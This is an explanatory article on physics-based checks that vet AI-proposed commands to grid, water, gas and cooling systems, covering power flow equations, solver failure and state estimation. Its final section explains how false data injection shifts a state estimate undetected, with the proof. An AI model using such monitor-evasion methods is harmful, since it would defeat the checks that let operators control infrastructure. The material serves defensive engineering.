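# Physics-based checks on AI control of critical infrastructure

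## What a physical check is and where it sits

A physical check is a safeguard that sits between an AI system and the machinery it helps to run in power grids, water networks, cooling plants and other infrastructure. When the AI system suggests an action, such as raising a pump's flow or opening a circuit breaker, the check uses physical laws and equipment data to predict what the action would do. It releases the command only if the predicted result is possible and acceptable. The AI system, called the proposer, may be an optimizer that searches for cheaper ways to run a plant, a controller trained on operating data, or an agent built on a large language model.

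The machinery belongs to operational technology (OT), the computers and devices that measure and control physical equipment, as opposed to the office computers that handle documents and payments. An error in OT can cause physical damage, and nobody can restore an overflowed tank or a burned-out transformer from a backup. This is the basic reason for testing a command before it takes effect. The practice is much older than AI. In the 19th century, railway engineers built mechanisms that stopped signalmen from making dangerous lever movements.

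### The layers of a control system

The lowest layer of an infrastructure control system consists of sensors, which measure a physical property such as level, pressure or voltage, and actuators, the valves, breakers and motors that change it. The next layer up is a local controller, often a programmable logic controller (PLC), which is a small, rugged computer wired to the equipment. The controller compares the sensor's reading with a setpoint, or target value, and adjusts the actuator to reduce the difference. A household thermostat controls a boiler in the same way.

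Supervisory control sits above the local controllers. A network spread over a wide area, such as a pipeline, a grid or a railway, usually has a SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) system, which gathers readings from remote sites into a control centre and sends commands back. A single site, such as a refinery or a water treatment works, more often has a distributed control system. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) gives an example in which the control centre polls its field devices at fixed intervals, such as every 5 or 60 seconds, and sends new setpoints as required. Control loops can be nested, with the result of one becoming the setpoint of another, and their cycle times range from milliseconds to minutes. Human operators work at this level, watching screens and changing setpoints by hand.

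The AI optimizer or agent is the top layer. It uses much the same measurements as the operators, often along with forecasts and prices, to produce setpoints or schedules, such as holding a tank at 60% or charging a battery at 20 megawatts until six o'clock. In this arrangement, the AI does not move a valve itself; the layers below carry out its targets. A PLC typically holds whatever target it receives, and its program may cover only one pump or valve, so the lower layers can execute a bad setpoint very accurately.

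### One command, from proposal to pump

Suppose an optimizer runs the pumps of a town's water network. At two in the morning, when electricity is cheap, it proposes to refill a tank by running pump 3 at 100 cubic metres an hour for one hour.

The command first reaches a gateway, which verifies who sent it, whether the format is right and whether the sender has permission to operate pump 3. It then reaches the physical check, which also needs a state estimate and a plant model. The state estimate, computed from measurements, is the best available description of the system's present condition, including how full the tank is, which valves are open and which pumps are running. The plant model consists of the equations and equipment data that the check uses to predict what an action will do. With these, the check calculates the flow and the tank level over the next hour and compares them with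 the limits.

If the command passes, the SCADA system writes the new setpoint to the PLC at the pumping station, and the PLC speeds up the motor until the flow meter reads 100. If the command fails, it doesn't reach the PLC. The pump may stay on its previous setpoint, or a fallback controller (a simple, well-understood controller that can run the equipment without the proposer) may take over. The check protects the tank only if the optimizer has no other route to the PLC.

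*GURU* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for a nuclear reactor. A learned layer proposes and ranks candidate actions, such as corrections to the control drums, the rotating cylinders that regulate the chain reaction. A physics layer then runs around 100 variations of the exact action through validated physics and rates its physical validity before any command reaches an actuator. The physics layer's veto is "non-compensatory", meaning that a high ranking from the learned layer cannot offset a violated constraint. This distinguishes a check from a penalty term inside the optimizer, where a large enough expected saving could outweigh a small violation.

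### Authorised, possible, within limits

Releasing a command involves three judgements that people often confuse: whether the command is well formed and authorised, whether it is physically possible, and whether it keeps the system within its limits. An action is admissible if it is both physically possible and within limits.

Take a tank that holds 500 m³ and is half full, with a pump that delivers at most 200 m³/h. Ignore any outflow. If the pump runs at a steady rate *q* for a time *t*, the volume in the tank is

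*V* = 250 + *q* × *t*

and the command is admissible if *q* lies between 0 and 200 m³/h and *V* never rises above 500 m³.

| Command | Authorised? | Possible? | Within limits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add 100 m³ in 15 minutes | Yes | No: needs 400 m³/h | Does not arise |
| Pump 200 m³/h for three hours | Yes | Yes | No: 850 m³ into a 500 m³ tank |
| Pump 100 m³/h for one hour | Yes | Yes | Yes: ends at 350 m³ |
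| Pump 100 m³/h for one hour, sent from a stolen account | No | Yes | Yes: ends at 350 m³ |

Given the impossible command, the pump would run at full speed and deliver 50 m³ in the quarter of an hour. This causes trouble later if the optimizer plans the morning as if the tank had received 100 m³. An impossible command also indicates an error, such as mixed-up units or the wrong pump in the optimizer's data. The three-hour command contains no such error. The pump can run at the commanded rate throughout, so a check of the pump rate alone would let the command through, even though the tank would overflow after an hour and a quarter.

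Physical checks do not help against the stolen account. *Physical AI* (2026), an overview of AI systems that act on the physical world, notes that an attacker can alter a planner's valid command on its way to the controller. It argues that independent physical constraints add a boundary when something upstream fails, but do not replace protection against unauthorised control. An intruder who respected every limit could still draw each reservoir in a town down to its permitted minimum on the night before a heatwave.

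*Silent Failures in Physical AI* (2026), a literature review, divides checks slightly differently, into semantic, state, physical and operational checks, all of which come before an action reaches hardware. The useful addition is the state check, which tests whether the state estimate is reliable enough to support the action. Suppose the level sensor is stuck at 250 m³ while the tank holds 450 m³. The physical check then passes 100 m³/h for one hour, and the tank overflows. This is an unsafe acceptance, meaning the check releases an action that breaks a real limit. If the stuck sensor also caused the optimizer to request more water, one fault has made both components fail, which engineers call a common-cause failure.

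The opposite error is a false rejection, where the check blocks an action that would have been safe. For example, if the utility installs a 400 m³/h pump and nobody updates the plant model, the check will keep blocking commands to add 100 m³ in 15 minutes. This is a model mismatch, a difference between the plant model or its data and the real system. A mismatch can also cause unsafe acceptances, such as when a worn pump or a silted tank has less capacity than the records show.

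Being inside the limits now may not be enough either. If shutting off the inflow takes ten minutes, a pump at full rate adds another 33 m³ before it stops, so any level above about 467 m³ with that pump running will lead to an overflow. A safe set therefore contains only states inside the limits from which the controls can always keep the system inside them.

Checking a real network takes more than one line of arithmetic. For electricity, the counterpart of the tank formula is the power flow, a calculation of the voltages and line flows that result from a given pattern of generation and demand. A proposed generator setting can fail in the same two ways as the tank commands. The generator may be unable to produce that output, or it may produce it and overload a line elsewhere.

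### Older devices that do similar work

Engineers have long put automatic protection beneath human operators and ordinary software. The simplest kind is the interlock, which blocks an action unless some condition holds. An interlock can stop a pump from starting while its inlet valve is closed, or keep a railway signal at red while the points lead into the path of another train. Its designers work out the dangerous combinations beforehand and build it to block them, so it makes no predictions itself.

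A protective relay measures the current and voltage on a piece of electrical equipment and trips a breaker when the readings indicate a fault, typically within a fraction of a second. Waiting for instructions from the control centre would take too long. According to NIST, such devices in most cases have local programming that lets them act on their own.

Automatic train protection is probably the system most similar to a physical check, because it predicts whether a train can stop in time. It compares the train's speed with the highest speed from which the brakes could still stop it before the next danger point. If the driver has not started braking in time, the system applies the brakes. A train travelling at 40 metres per second and braking at a steady 0.5 metres per second squared needs *v*²/(2*a*), or 1,600 metres, to stop. The system has all the parts of a physical check in simple form: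 a plant model (the braking equation), a state estimate (speed and position) and a limit (the danger point).

Chemical plants, refineries and nuclear sites rely on a safety instrumented system, a separate control system whose only task is to bring a process to a safe state when a limit is reached. It has its own sensors, logic, and valves or switches. Designers traditionally kept it physically apart from the ordinary control system so that a failure in one could not disable the other, but some modern versions exchange data with the ordinary system.

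Even with these devices in place, a physical check is useful because it can reject a bad command before any relay has to trip. Relays and safety instrumented systems respond once a measurement has left its safe range, often by switching something off. That may be right for a chemical reactor, but in a town's water or power supply it causes an outage. A safety instrumented system is also designed around hazards identified beforehand, so it may not cover a combination of settings that an optimizer finds and its designers never considered.

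A physical check cannot replace protective devices such as relays, because it examines commands, and a burst main or a lightning strike happens without a command.

### What a learned proposer changes

Ordinary control software issues commands according to rules that an engineer can read. A human operator is less predictable but usually knows the plant, and may well notice typing 2,000 instead of 200. Engineers developed the older protective devices when commands came from these two sources.

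A learned system's behaviour comes from training, but the training data are a poor guide to it. *Agentic Physical AI toward a Domain-Specific Foundation Model for Energy Systems* (2025), for example, describes a compact language model trained on synthetic reactor-control scenarios with balanced examples of four families of control action. In use, 95% of the model's actions followed a single strategy. That strategy may be a good one, but a safety engineer who had studied the training set would be unlikely to have predicted the imbalance, and engineers cannot write interlocks for behaviour they do not know about.

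The same paper warns that general-purpose models can give plausible answers that violate physical constraints. Models have become much stronger since then and presumably no longer make many of those mistakes. But a check is useful even when the model proposing commands is good at physics. A very capable optimizer with an outdated pump rating or a badly chosen objective will also produce wrong commands, and they will look just as convincing to a reviewer.

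A more practical difficulty is the form of the AI's output. *Silent Failures in Physical AI* observes that older runtime monitors could rely on explicit state variables and well-defined safe sets, whereas a learned system may produce a plan, a route or something close to program code. An instruction such as "Refill the upper tank before the morning peak" contains no flow rate, so some component has to translate it into rates and durations before any equation applies, and that translation can also be wrong.

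Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) argue in *Resilience Meets Autonomy* that AI systems cope with the kinds of variation represented in their training data but struggle with cascading failures that exceed it. Physics has its clearest advantage in these conditions, because conservation of mass still holds during a crisis. The plant model as a whole is less dependable, because a burst pipe, for example, makes its map of the network wrong.

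### Advice and direct control

How important the check is depends on how the AI's output is used. An advisory system makes a recommendation, and an operator decides whether to follow it. A system in direct control writes the setpoint itself, as Google's cooling system for its data centres has done since 2018. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), joint guidance from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners, makes a similar distinction and urges caution with active systems because problems can escalate before operators notice them.

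Sharma and Pursiainen add an intermediate case, in which the AI acts on its own while a person watches and can override it. They would require human approval beforehand for high-consequence work such as restoring service after a failure. They accept full automation for balancing a grid within milliseconds, where no person could react in time, provided that safety constraints and fallbacks are in place. In an advisory system, a physical check can remove impossible recommendations before an operator sees them. In the millisecond case, only an automatic check can stop a command before it takes effect.

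Most uses of AI that utilities have publicly described are advisory. On 17 September 2026, New York's utility regulator ordered electric, gas and water companies to list every use of AI in their operations within 60 days, citing risks to safety and reliability. Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* reports the order alongside existing uses such as outage prediction, equipment inspection and freeing up grid connections for large customers, none of which involves writing a setpoint. A month later, *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) described utilities using AI to forecast demand and prioritise maintenance, and reported that outputs nobody can audit were holding back wider deployment.

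AI is also starting to control infrastructure directly, though the evidence for this is thinner. Lee (2026) wrote in September, in *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first*, that power grids, factories and data centres are moving AI from supporting roles into the control loop, and that some operators are exploring agents for battery, solar and wind farms. Lee runs Dragos, which sells OT security, and names sectors without counting installations, so this is weak evidence for any particular rate of adoption.

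The broadest recent statement is *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026), which the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published on 3 December 2026. Pendleton and colleagues write that AI is becoming essential to managing the energy grid and keeping transport safe, and that adoption is outpacing the ability to guard against the risks. They compare this with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet and took on cyber threats they still struggle with. They also expect AI to displace human labour gradually, leaving people fewer opportunities to intervene in real time or reverse course. If they are right, some of today's advisory systems will lose the operator who now reads each recommendation before equipment acts on it.

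## Testing an action against the laws of physics

Checking the tank in the previous section took one line of arithmetic because water entered it through a single pipe. In a network, a change at one point alters the flows at many others, so a check has to find flows and voltages (or pressures, or temperatures) that obey the laws of physics throughout the network. The simplest case is a steady state, where the flows have settled after the action. Modeling effects that build up over hours takes more equations.

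Under the first law, conservation, whatever flows into a junction of the network must flow out or go to a customer, since nothing accumulates there in a steady state. A second law relates the flow along each line or pipe to a difference between its two ends, such as in pressure. The check enters the proposed action into the equations for these laws and tries to solve them. If they have no solution, the action is impossible. Otherwise, the check compares the solution with the equipment limits.

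In *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems*, Su, Wu and colleagues (2024) count the power balance at each junction of a grid among the hard constraints on a learned controller. They note that keeping an action within its own range is easy, but guaranteeing that the resulting state stays within limits is much harder, because voltages and line flows depend nonlinearly on the action.

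### The linear model of a power grid

Engineers call the junctions of a power grid buses. In an alternating-current grid, the voltage at every bus rises and falls 50 or 60 times a second, and the peaks at one bus come slightly earlier than the peaks at the next. This lead, expressed as an angle, drives active power along the line between the two buses. Active power, measured in megawatts (MW), is the part of the flow that does useful work.

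The simplest model, the DC power flow, makes the flow on a line proportional to the difference in angle:

flow from *i* to *k* = (*θ*ᵢ − *θ*ₖ) / *X*ᵢₖ

*P*ᵢ = Σₖ (*θ*ᵢ − *θ*ₖ) / *X*ᵢₖ

Here *θ*ᵢ is the angle at bus *i* in radians, *X*ᵢₖ is the reactance of the line (its opposition to alternating current due to its magnetic field), and *P*ᵢ is generation minus demand at the bus. The sum runs over the lines that meet at bus *i*, so the second equation is the conservation law. The name comes from the resemblance to Ohm's law for a direct-current circuit, although the grid itself runs on alternating current.

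*A Survey of Relaxations and Approximations of the Power Flow Equations* (Molzahn and Hiskens, 2019) derives the DC power flow model by ignoring line resistance, assuming that every voltage is close to its nominal value, replacing the sine of each angle difference with the difference itself, and dropping reactive power. The model therefore has no losses and gives no information about voltage, but it is linear, so it always has exactly one solution, which a computer finds in a single step.

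### The full equations

The full AC power flow keeps the voltages and has two equations for each bus:

*P*ᵢ = *V*ᵢ Σₖ *V*ₖ [*G*ᵢₖ cos(*θ*ᵢ − *θ*ₖ) + *B*ᵢₖ sin(*θ*ᵢ − *θ*ₖ)]

*Q*ᵢ = *V*ᵢ Σₖ *V*ₖ [*G*ᵢₖ sin(*θ*ᵢ − *θ*ₖ) − *B*ᵢₖ cos(*θ*ᵢ − *θ*ₖ)]

*V*ᵢ is the size of the voltage at bus *i*, and *G* and *B* come from the resistances and reactances of the lines. *Q*ᵢ is reactive power, which flows back and forth between generators and the magnetic and electric fields of lines, motors and transformers. It does no useful work over a full cycle, but it uses line capacity and strongly affects voltage. Line ratings often limit real and reactive power combined, in megavolt-amperes (MVA).

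A load bus normally fixes *P* and *Q*, and a generator bus fixes *P* and *V*. One generator, at the slack bus, covers the remaining difference, including losses.

These equations still describe a simplified grid. The usual version treats the three phases of the supply as equally loaded, and Molzahn and Hiskens recommend a three-phase version, especially for local distribution networks. The equations also describe only the settled state, so they do not show whether the grid survives the first seconds after a switch opens. Transformers and capacitors that regulate voltage also react to the action, so the solver has to work out their new settings.

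### Opening one of two lines

Suppose a power station feeds a town over two parallel lines. On a 100 MVA base, where 1 per unit of power means 100 MW, line 1 has a reactance of 0.1 and a rating of 120 MW. Line 2 has a reactance of 0.2 and a rating of 80 MW. The town draws 150 MW, and an optimizer proposes to open line 1.

Before line 1 is opened, both lines have the same angle difference across them, so line 1, which has half the reactance, carries 100 MW and line 2 carries 50 MW. Opening line 1 moves the full 150 MW to line 2, almost twice that line's rating. The DC equations are enough to show that the command is possible but not admissible.

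Now let the town's demand rise to 300 MW with line 1 still open. Assume that the station holds its voltage at 1 per unit, that the town draws no reactive power (it has unity power factor), and that no equipment in the town supports the voltage. For one line without resistance, the AC equations reduce to

*P* = *V* sin *θ* / *X*  and  0 = (*V* cos *θ* − *V*²) / *X*

where *V* is the town's voltage. The second equation gives *V* = cos *θ*, and putting this into the first gives

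*P* = sin *θ* cos *θ* / *X* = sin 2*θ* / (2*X*)

A sine cannot exceed 1, so the line can deliver at most 1/(2*X*), which is 2.5 per unit or 250 MW. Delivering 300 MW would require a sine of 1.2, so the AC equations have no solution. The DC equations still return an angle and a flow that look plausible.

| Case | DC result | AC result |
|---|---|---|
| Both lines, 150 MW | Angle 5.7° | Angle 5.8°, town's voltage 0.995 |
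| Line 2 only, 150 MW | Angle 17.2° | Angle 18.4°, town's voltage 0.949 |
| Line 2 only, 300 MW | Angle 34.4° | No solution |

A check built on the DC equations would still block this command, because 300 MW is far above the 80 MW rating. But the rating usually limits how hot the conductor may get and has little to do with the 250 MW. If the utility restrung line 2 with heavier wire, raising its rating to 350 MW but leaving its reactance about the same, the DC check would compare 300 with 350 and release the command. The town's voltage would then sag as its equipment drew more current, until the load fell or protective relays disconnected it.

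*A Comparison of the AC and DC Power Flow Models* (Overbye, Cheng and Sun, 2004) uses the same two-bus case as its example of completely wrong DC results. Any check that relies on the simplified DC equations can pass an impossible action, including TwinGridShield, a check for language-model agents.

The town lacks reactive power. If local equipment supplied 100 megavars (Mvar, the unit of reactive power) to hold the voltage at 1 per unit, the line could carry the 300 MW. With enough reactive support, the line's limit would be 1/*X*, or 500 MW. The DC equations are the same with or without that equipment, so they cannot show whether the town would get its 300 MW or lose power.

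### When the solver finds nothing

Unlike those in the example, the AC equations for a large grid can't be solved by rearranging them. The usual method, Newton-Raphson, starts with a guess at every voltage and angle, calculates how far each bus is from balance, and uses a linear approximation to improve the guess. It repeats the last two steps until the remaining imbalance, called the mismatch, is tiny. If the guesses never settle, the program reports that it failed to converge.

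When a power flow solver fails to find a solution, the proposed action is often physically impossible, but the solver may instead have started from a poor guess. Overbye and colleagues say that the textbook starting guess, with all voltages equal, rarely works on large, realistic grids. They also say that the region of guesses leading to the right solution is fractal, so two nearly identical guesses can lead to different results.

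Solvers can also give different results for the same case. *Benchmarking CPU, GPU, and ML Power-Flow Solvers from 14 to 70,000 Buses* (Donnot, Tazi and colleagues, 2026) included a set of 118-bus cases chosen to lie close to the point where solutions disappear. The widely used program pandapower failed to converge on three of them, while the team's new solver converged on nearly all the cases within the same budget. These results don't settle whether those three cases had solutions, and a check faces the same uncertainty when its solver fails to converge.

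Convergence can also mislead. When line 2 alone carries 150 MW, the example has a second solution, in which the town's voltage is only 0.32 per unit. As the load grows, the two solutions move closer together until they merge at 250 MW. Neupane and Cui (2026), in *A Cycle-Based Solvability Condition for Real Power Flow Equations*, warn that in heavily loaded systems this closeness makes Newton-Raphson more likely to converge to an unstable solution.

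A proof of impossibility has to rule out every combination of voltages, including those no solver has tried. A convex relaxation can do this by replacing the set of solutions, which may have holes and separate pieces, with a larger set that contains it and has no holes, gaps or dents. Algorithms can search this larger set completely. If it is empty, the original set must be empty too.

If a relaxation has no solution, neither do the real equations, but as Molzahn and Hiskens explain, finding a solution to the relaxation does not prove that the real equations have one. An approximation such as the DC power flow proves neither, because its solutions need not include the real ones.

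*A Sufficient Condition for Power Flow Insolvability* (Molzahn, Lesieutre and DeMarco, 2012) turns this idea into a practical test. The test lets the voltage at the slack bus vary, with the other generator voltages changing in proportion, and looks for the lowest slack voltage at which the grid could deliver the specified power. Finding the exact minimum is hard, but solving a convex problem gives a lower bound on it. If this bound is higher than the slack bus's specified voltage, the case has no solution.

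In the two-line example, a station holding voltage *V*₁ can send at most *V*₁²/(2*X*) down the line. Sending 300 MW requires at least 1.095 per unit, but the station holds only 1. The load would have to fall to (1/1.095)² ≈ 0.83 of 300 MW, which gives the 250 MW limit again.

Molzahn and colleagues scaled up all the generation and demand together on a standard 14-bus test grid. Newton-Raphson found solutions up to 4.059 times the original level and failed at 4.060, where the proof that no solution exists also began to apply. On a 118-bus grid, the solver found solutions up to 3.18 times the original level, but the proof applied only from 3.27. A separate calculation, which followed the solution as the load grew, found that it disappeared at about 3.185, so the levels between there and 3.27 probably have no solution either. A check would find no solution at those levels and could not prove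 that none exists.

The other drawback is the size of the test's matrix, which has (2*n*)² entries for *n* buses, or 400 million for a grid of 10,000 buses. Molzahn and colleagues wrote that this prevented them from solving the test directly for large systems.

Other certificates prove that a solution does exist. Neupane and Cui give one for lossless lines and fixed voltages. It uses simple algebra to show that some set of flows balances at every bus, stays below each line's maximum, and has angle differences that add up to zero around every loop. The town at 300 MW would pass this kind of test, because the line's maximum is 500 MW when both voltages are fixed at 1 per unit. That result would be mathematically correct, but it would apply only to a town with voltage support.

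*Power Flow Solvability with Volt-Var Controlled Inverter-Based Resources* (2026) offers a certificate that the power flow equations have a solution within an allowed range of voltages, for grids in which solar and battery inverters help regulate voltage. The certificate does not guarantee that any particular solver will find that solution.

A sensible check would withhold a command when it finds neither a solution nor a proof that none exists, but record the command as undecided rather than impossible. An undecided command may need only a better starting guess, not a search for errors in the proposer's data. Knowing how far a failed case is from being solvable also helps. *Multi-Period Sparse Optimization for Proactive Grid Blackout Diagnosis* (2025) describes a method that adds an adjustable source at each bus and calculates how much each would have to supply to make the case solvable.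 In the example, the town would need either 50 MW less demand or about 55 Mvar of local reactive power for a solution to exist, and even then its voltage would be far too low.

### Water, gas and heat

The equations for other networks also combine a balance at each junction with a law for each pipe, but an impossible action shows up differently in each network.

In a water network, the flows into a junction equal the flows out plus the local demand. Friction determines the rest. Engineers describe the energy of the water by its head, the height in metres to which it would rise in an open tube, and a common formula for the head lost along a pipe, Hazen-Williams, has the form

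*H*ᵢ − *H*ⱼ = *r* *q*^1.852

for a flow *q* from junction *i* to junction *j*. The constant *r* depends on the pipe's length, diameter and roughness. Take a pipe that loses 10 m of head at 100 m³/h, running from a reservoir 50 m above a district. At that flow the district has 40 m of head left. At 200 m³/h the loss is 36 m, which leaves 14 m and probably breaks the utility's minimum pressure.

At 300 m³/h the loss would be 76 m, and the equations put the district's head at −26 m. The solver still converges, because a network of ordinary pipes with a reservoir has a mathematical solution for any demand. But the result is physically impossible, since water starts to boil at about 10 m below atmospheric pressure. In a water network, the check therefore has to examine the computed pressures, because an impossible action won't make the solver fail. A pump also provides less head the more water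 it moves, so a proposed flow is possible only if the pump can still overcome the friction at that flow.

Gas is compressible, and this changes the pipe law. For steady flow in a long pipeline, a standard form is

*p*ᵢ² − *p*ⱼ² = *K* *q*²

where *p* is the absolute pressure at each end and *q* the flow. If gas enters at 60 bar and leaves at 50 bar, *K* *q*² is 1,100. Raising the flow by 35% brings the outlet down to about 40 bar, which might be the lowest pressure that a power station downstream accepts. Doubling the flow would require a *p*ⱼ² of −800, and no pressure has a negative square. This is close to the electrical case, since the equations simply have no solution. The steady equation is less useful over short periods, because a pipeline stores gas and can deliver more than it receives for some hours.

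For cooling, the conserved quantity is energy. Water that carries heat away from a building or a data centre satisfies

*Q* = *m* *c* (*T*out − *T*in)

where *Q* is here the heat removed per second, *m* the mass of water flowing per second, and *c* its specific heat, about 4.19 kJ per kilogram and degree. Removing 1 MW of heat with a 10-degree rise takes 24 kg of water a second. If an optimizer proposes to save pumping energy by halving the flow, the rise becomes 20 degrees, and water that enters at 18°C leaves at 38°C. The check can compare this with what the servers and the chiller tolerate.

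Two kinds of cooling command are impossible. The first would require a steady temperature when the servers produce more heat than the chiller can remove. If the chiller can remove only 0.9 MW and the heat load is higher, the temperature keeps climbing until something trips or the servers slow down. The second would require heat to flow the wrong way. An ordinary cooling tower cannot cool water below the wet-bulb temperature, the lowest temperature that evaporation into the surrounding air can reach. When this is 20°C, the tower cannot reach a setpoint of 15°C however fast the fans run, and checking the heat balance alone would not reveal the problem.

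### A fast model or an accurate one

The traditional objection to using the AC equations for every command, even if they are more reliable, is that the calculations take too long. Grid operators normally require a grid to survive the loss of any single line, transformer or generator, a rule known as N-1, so checking one proposed action can require thousands of power flow calculations. The two-line town fails this rule before anyone opens a switch, because it can safely lose either line only if it draws 80 MW or less. Overbye and colleagues described a model of the eastern North American grid with 57,000 lines. Testing the loss of each line would have taken almost 16 hours at one second per outage.

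Computers and methods have improved greatly since 2004. Artoisenet and Verstraete (2026), in *Sparse Generalized-Admittance AC Power Flow for Fast Contingency Analysis and Remedial-Action Assessment*, report 1.14 milliseconds per line outage on a 1,354-bus model and 6.76 milliseconds on a 9,241-bus model. They do the slowest part of the calculation once, for the grid as it stands, and treat each outage as a small correction. A grid of the larger size might have 16,000 lines and transformers, so testing the loss of each would take less than two minutes. Their timings leave out the limits on how much reactive power a generator can supply. A check could not safely omit these limits, because a shortage of reactive power causes the failure in the town example.

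Parallel hardware reduces the time further. *Low-rank corrections to a shared reference Jacobian* (2026) describes a solver for graphics processors that ran faster than a fast program on 80 CPU cores for a 1,354-bus grid and nearly matched its speed for a 2,869-bus grid.

The DC equations remain much faster to solve. An engineer can use them to calculate in advance what share of each line's flow would move to every other line if that line failed. Testing an outage then takes little more than a multiplication. *Accelerated DC loadflow solver for topology optimization* (2025) reports a DC program about 1,000 times as fast as two common tools on an ordinary processor, and about 100,000 times as fast on a graphics processor. An optimizer needs this speed to compare millions of switching patterns, but a check that receives one command every few minutes does not.

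The DC model's loss of accuracy depends on the grid. Overbye and colleagues raised the demand on a 37-bus system in 126 steps and recorded which line limits restricted the cheapest safe way to run it. The DC model identified 254 of the 330 cases that the AC model found, or 77%. One reason it missed cases is that it ignores reactive power, so it tends to underestimate how heavily a line is loaded. In the two-line example, the DC equations give 150 MW for line 2, which actually carries 158 MVA at the station's end. Underestimates are the dangerous errors for a check because they lead it to accept unsafe actions.

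Rules of thumb for when to trust the DC model are not very reliable. One study that Molzahn and Hiskens cite found the model reasonably accurate if voltages stay within 10% of nominal and angle differences within 15 degrees. The town meets both conditions with two lines but exceeds the angle limit with one. Another study in their survey found no statistical pattern in the model's errors.

*Lossy DC Power Flow* (2016) cites work showing significant errors in the DC model once a line's resistance reaches a quarter of its reactance. The ratio averaged 0.38 in the 37-bus system, but the model's active power error there averaged only 1.25 MW per line after Overbye and colleagues added the expected losses to the demand. *Voltage-sensitive distribution factors for contingency analysis and topology optimization* (2025) found large errors in the standard DC model on a 2,869-bus grid, and an improved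 linear method mostly removed them.

A related problem arises when the proposer itself uses the DC equations. *Solutions of DC OPF are Never AC Feasible* (2019) concludes that the DC version of optimal power flow (OPF), the search for the cheapest way to meet demand within the grid's limits, never produces a schedule that is feasible under the AC equations. One cause is that a lossless model schedules exactly as much generation as demand, while real lines lose some power as heat. A check that held every generator to its proposed output would reject every such schedule, so the check has to let the slack generator make up the losses and then test whether that generator has the capacity.

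Donnot and colleagues tested nine physics-based power flow solvers and three learned models that imitate such solvers, on grids of up to 70,000 buses. The fastest learned model ran faster than the fastest conventional solver on one processor core, but slower when the conventional solver could use the whole processor. These results do not support the claim, sometimes made, that learned models offer both speed and accuracy for plain power flow.

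The difference in accuracy was larger. On the 118-bus grid, the best published learned model had an average power imbalance of 0.0027 per unit, or about 0.27 MVA, more than 1,000 times that of pandapower. In the cases close to having no solution, where a reliable check matters most, its imbalance rose to 0.22 per unit, or 22 MVA.

Donnot and colleagues also tested every physics-based solver with a separate script that put the solver's voltages back into the power flow equations and measured the mismatch. A check can use the same method, which takes far less computation than solving the equations. It can take a candidate solution from any fast program, substitute it into the AC equations, and compare the result with the limits itself. A wrong candidate then wastes time but cannot cause the check to release an impossible action.

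For most checks, it is reasonable to use DC equations to sort through large numbers of candidates and AC equations to decide whether a command goes out. More precision than that soon stops being useful, because the reactance in a utility's records or the reading from a meter may be wrong by several per cent. The benchmark's tolerance of 10⁻⁸ per unit, by comparison, is about one watt on a 100 MVA base.

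## Knowing the present state of the system

A check with correct equations can still give the wrong answer if its data about the system's current state is wrong. Suppose an optimizer proposes charging a battery in the earlier example's town with two lines, which would raise the town's draw from 75 to 110 MW. With both lines in service, line 1 would carry 73 MW and line 2 would carry 37 MW, well within their ratings of 120 and 80 MW. But if a maintenance crew opened line 1 an hour ago and nobody updated the check's data, the check would release the command and line 2 would be overloaded, because it would have to carry all 110 MW.

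Meter readings alone are not enough to determine the exact state of a power network, because some points have no meter, readings arrive at different times, and every meter has some error. Grid control centres therefore use state estimation, which calculates the voltages and angles that best fit all the readings together.

### Fitting a state to the readings

The calculation starts from the measurement equation

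*z* = *h*(*x*) + *e*

where *z* is the list of readings, *x* the list of unknown voltages and angles, and *e* the list of meter errors. The function *h* comes from the power flow equations and gives what each meter would read, without error, if the state were *x*. The number of readings has to be at least the number of unknowns, and any surplus helps to expose bad readings.

The usual method, weighted least squares, picks the state that minimises

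*J*(*x*) = Σᵢ (*z*ᵢ − *h*ᵢ(*x*))² / *σ*ᵢ²

Here *σ*ᵢ is the typical error (the standard deviation) of meter *i*, so an accurate meter counts for more than a crude one. With the AC equations, finding the minimum takes a step-by-step search that, like a power flow solver, can fail to converge. With the DC equations, *h*(*x*) is just a matrix *H* times *x*, and the best estimate has a formula:

*x̂* = (*H*ᵀ*WH*)⁻¹ *H*ᵀ*Wz*

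where *W* is a diagonal matrix of the weights 1/*σ*ᵢ².

In the DC model of the two-line town, the only unknown is the angle *θ* between the station and the town. Suppose the system has three meters, one on each line and one for the town's total demand, each with a typical error of 2 MW. They should read 1,000*θ*, 500*θ* and 1,500*θ* MW. They read 102, 49 and 150, which cannot all be right, because 102 and 49 add up to 151. The best fit is an angle of 0.1004 radians, which puts the flows at 100.4, 50.2 and 150.6 MW.

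The differences between the readings and the fitted values, called residuals, are 1.6, −1.2 and −0.6 MW. The residual test checks whether they are larger than ordinary meter error would explain. If the meter errors follow a normal distribution, *J*(*x̂*) follows a chi-squared distribution whose degrees of freedom equal the number of readings minus the number of unknowns, here two. An engineer who accepts a false alarm 5% of the time would set the threshold at 5.99. *J*(*x̂*) is 1.1 for these readings, so they pass the test.

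If the meter on line 2 sticks at 20 MW, the score jumps to 214. The estimator then removes the reading with the largest residual relative to its expected spread, which is the stuck one, and fits the rest again. The new estimate for line 2 is 50.3 MW, close to the true value, even though the line no longer has a working meter.

This only works when there are more readings than the estimator needs. If the demand meter were the only meter, the estimator could fit any reading perfectly, and the residual would always be zero.

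The test also assumes that the model of the network is correct. In the battery example, before charging starts, the three meters correctly read 0, 75 and 75 MW, but the model still shows line 1 in service. The readings fail the test by a wide margin, so the control centre learns that something is wrong, but the largest standardised residual belongs to the meter on line 2. A routine that assumes the breaker data are correct would therefore first discard the correct reading from line 2, which is about to overload.

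### False readings that fit

A stuck meter can be detected because its readings disagree with those of other meters. An attacker who alters several readings together can avoid this disagreement. In *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids* (2011), Liu, Ning and Reiter proved that in the linear model an attacker can shift the estimate by any amount without changing the residual. They presented a first version in 2009.

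The proof is short. Let the attacker add a list of false amounts *a* to the readings, with *a* = *Hc* for some list *c*. The false amounts are then exactly what the meters would show if the state had changed by *c*. Putting *z* + *Hc* into the formula for the estimate gives *x̂* + *c*, and the new residual is

(*z* + *Hc*) − *H*(*x̂* + *c*) = *z* − *Hx̂*

which is the old one. If the original readings passed the test, the false ones pass too.

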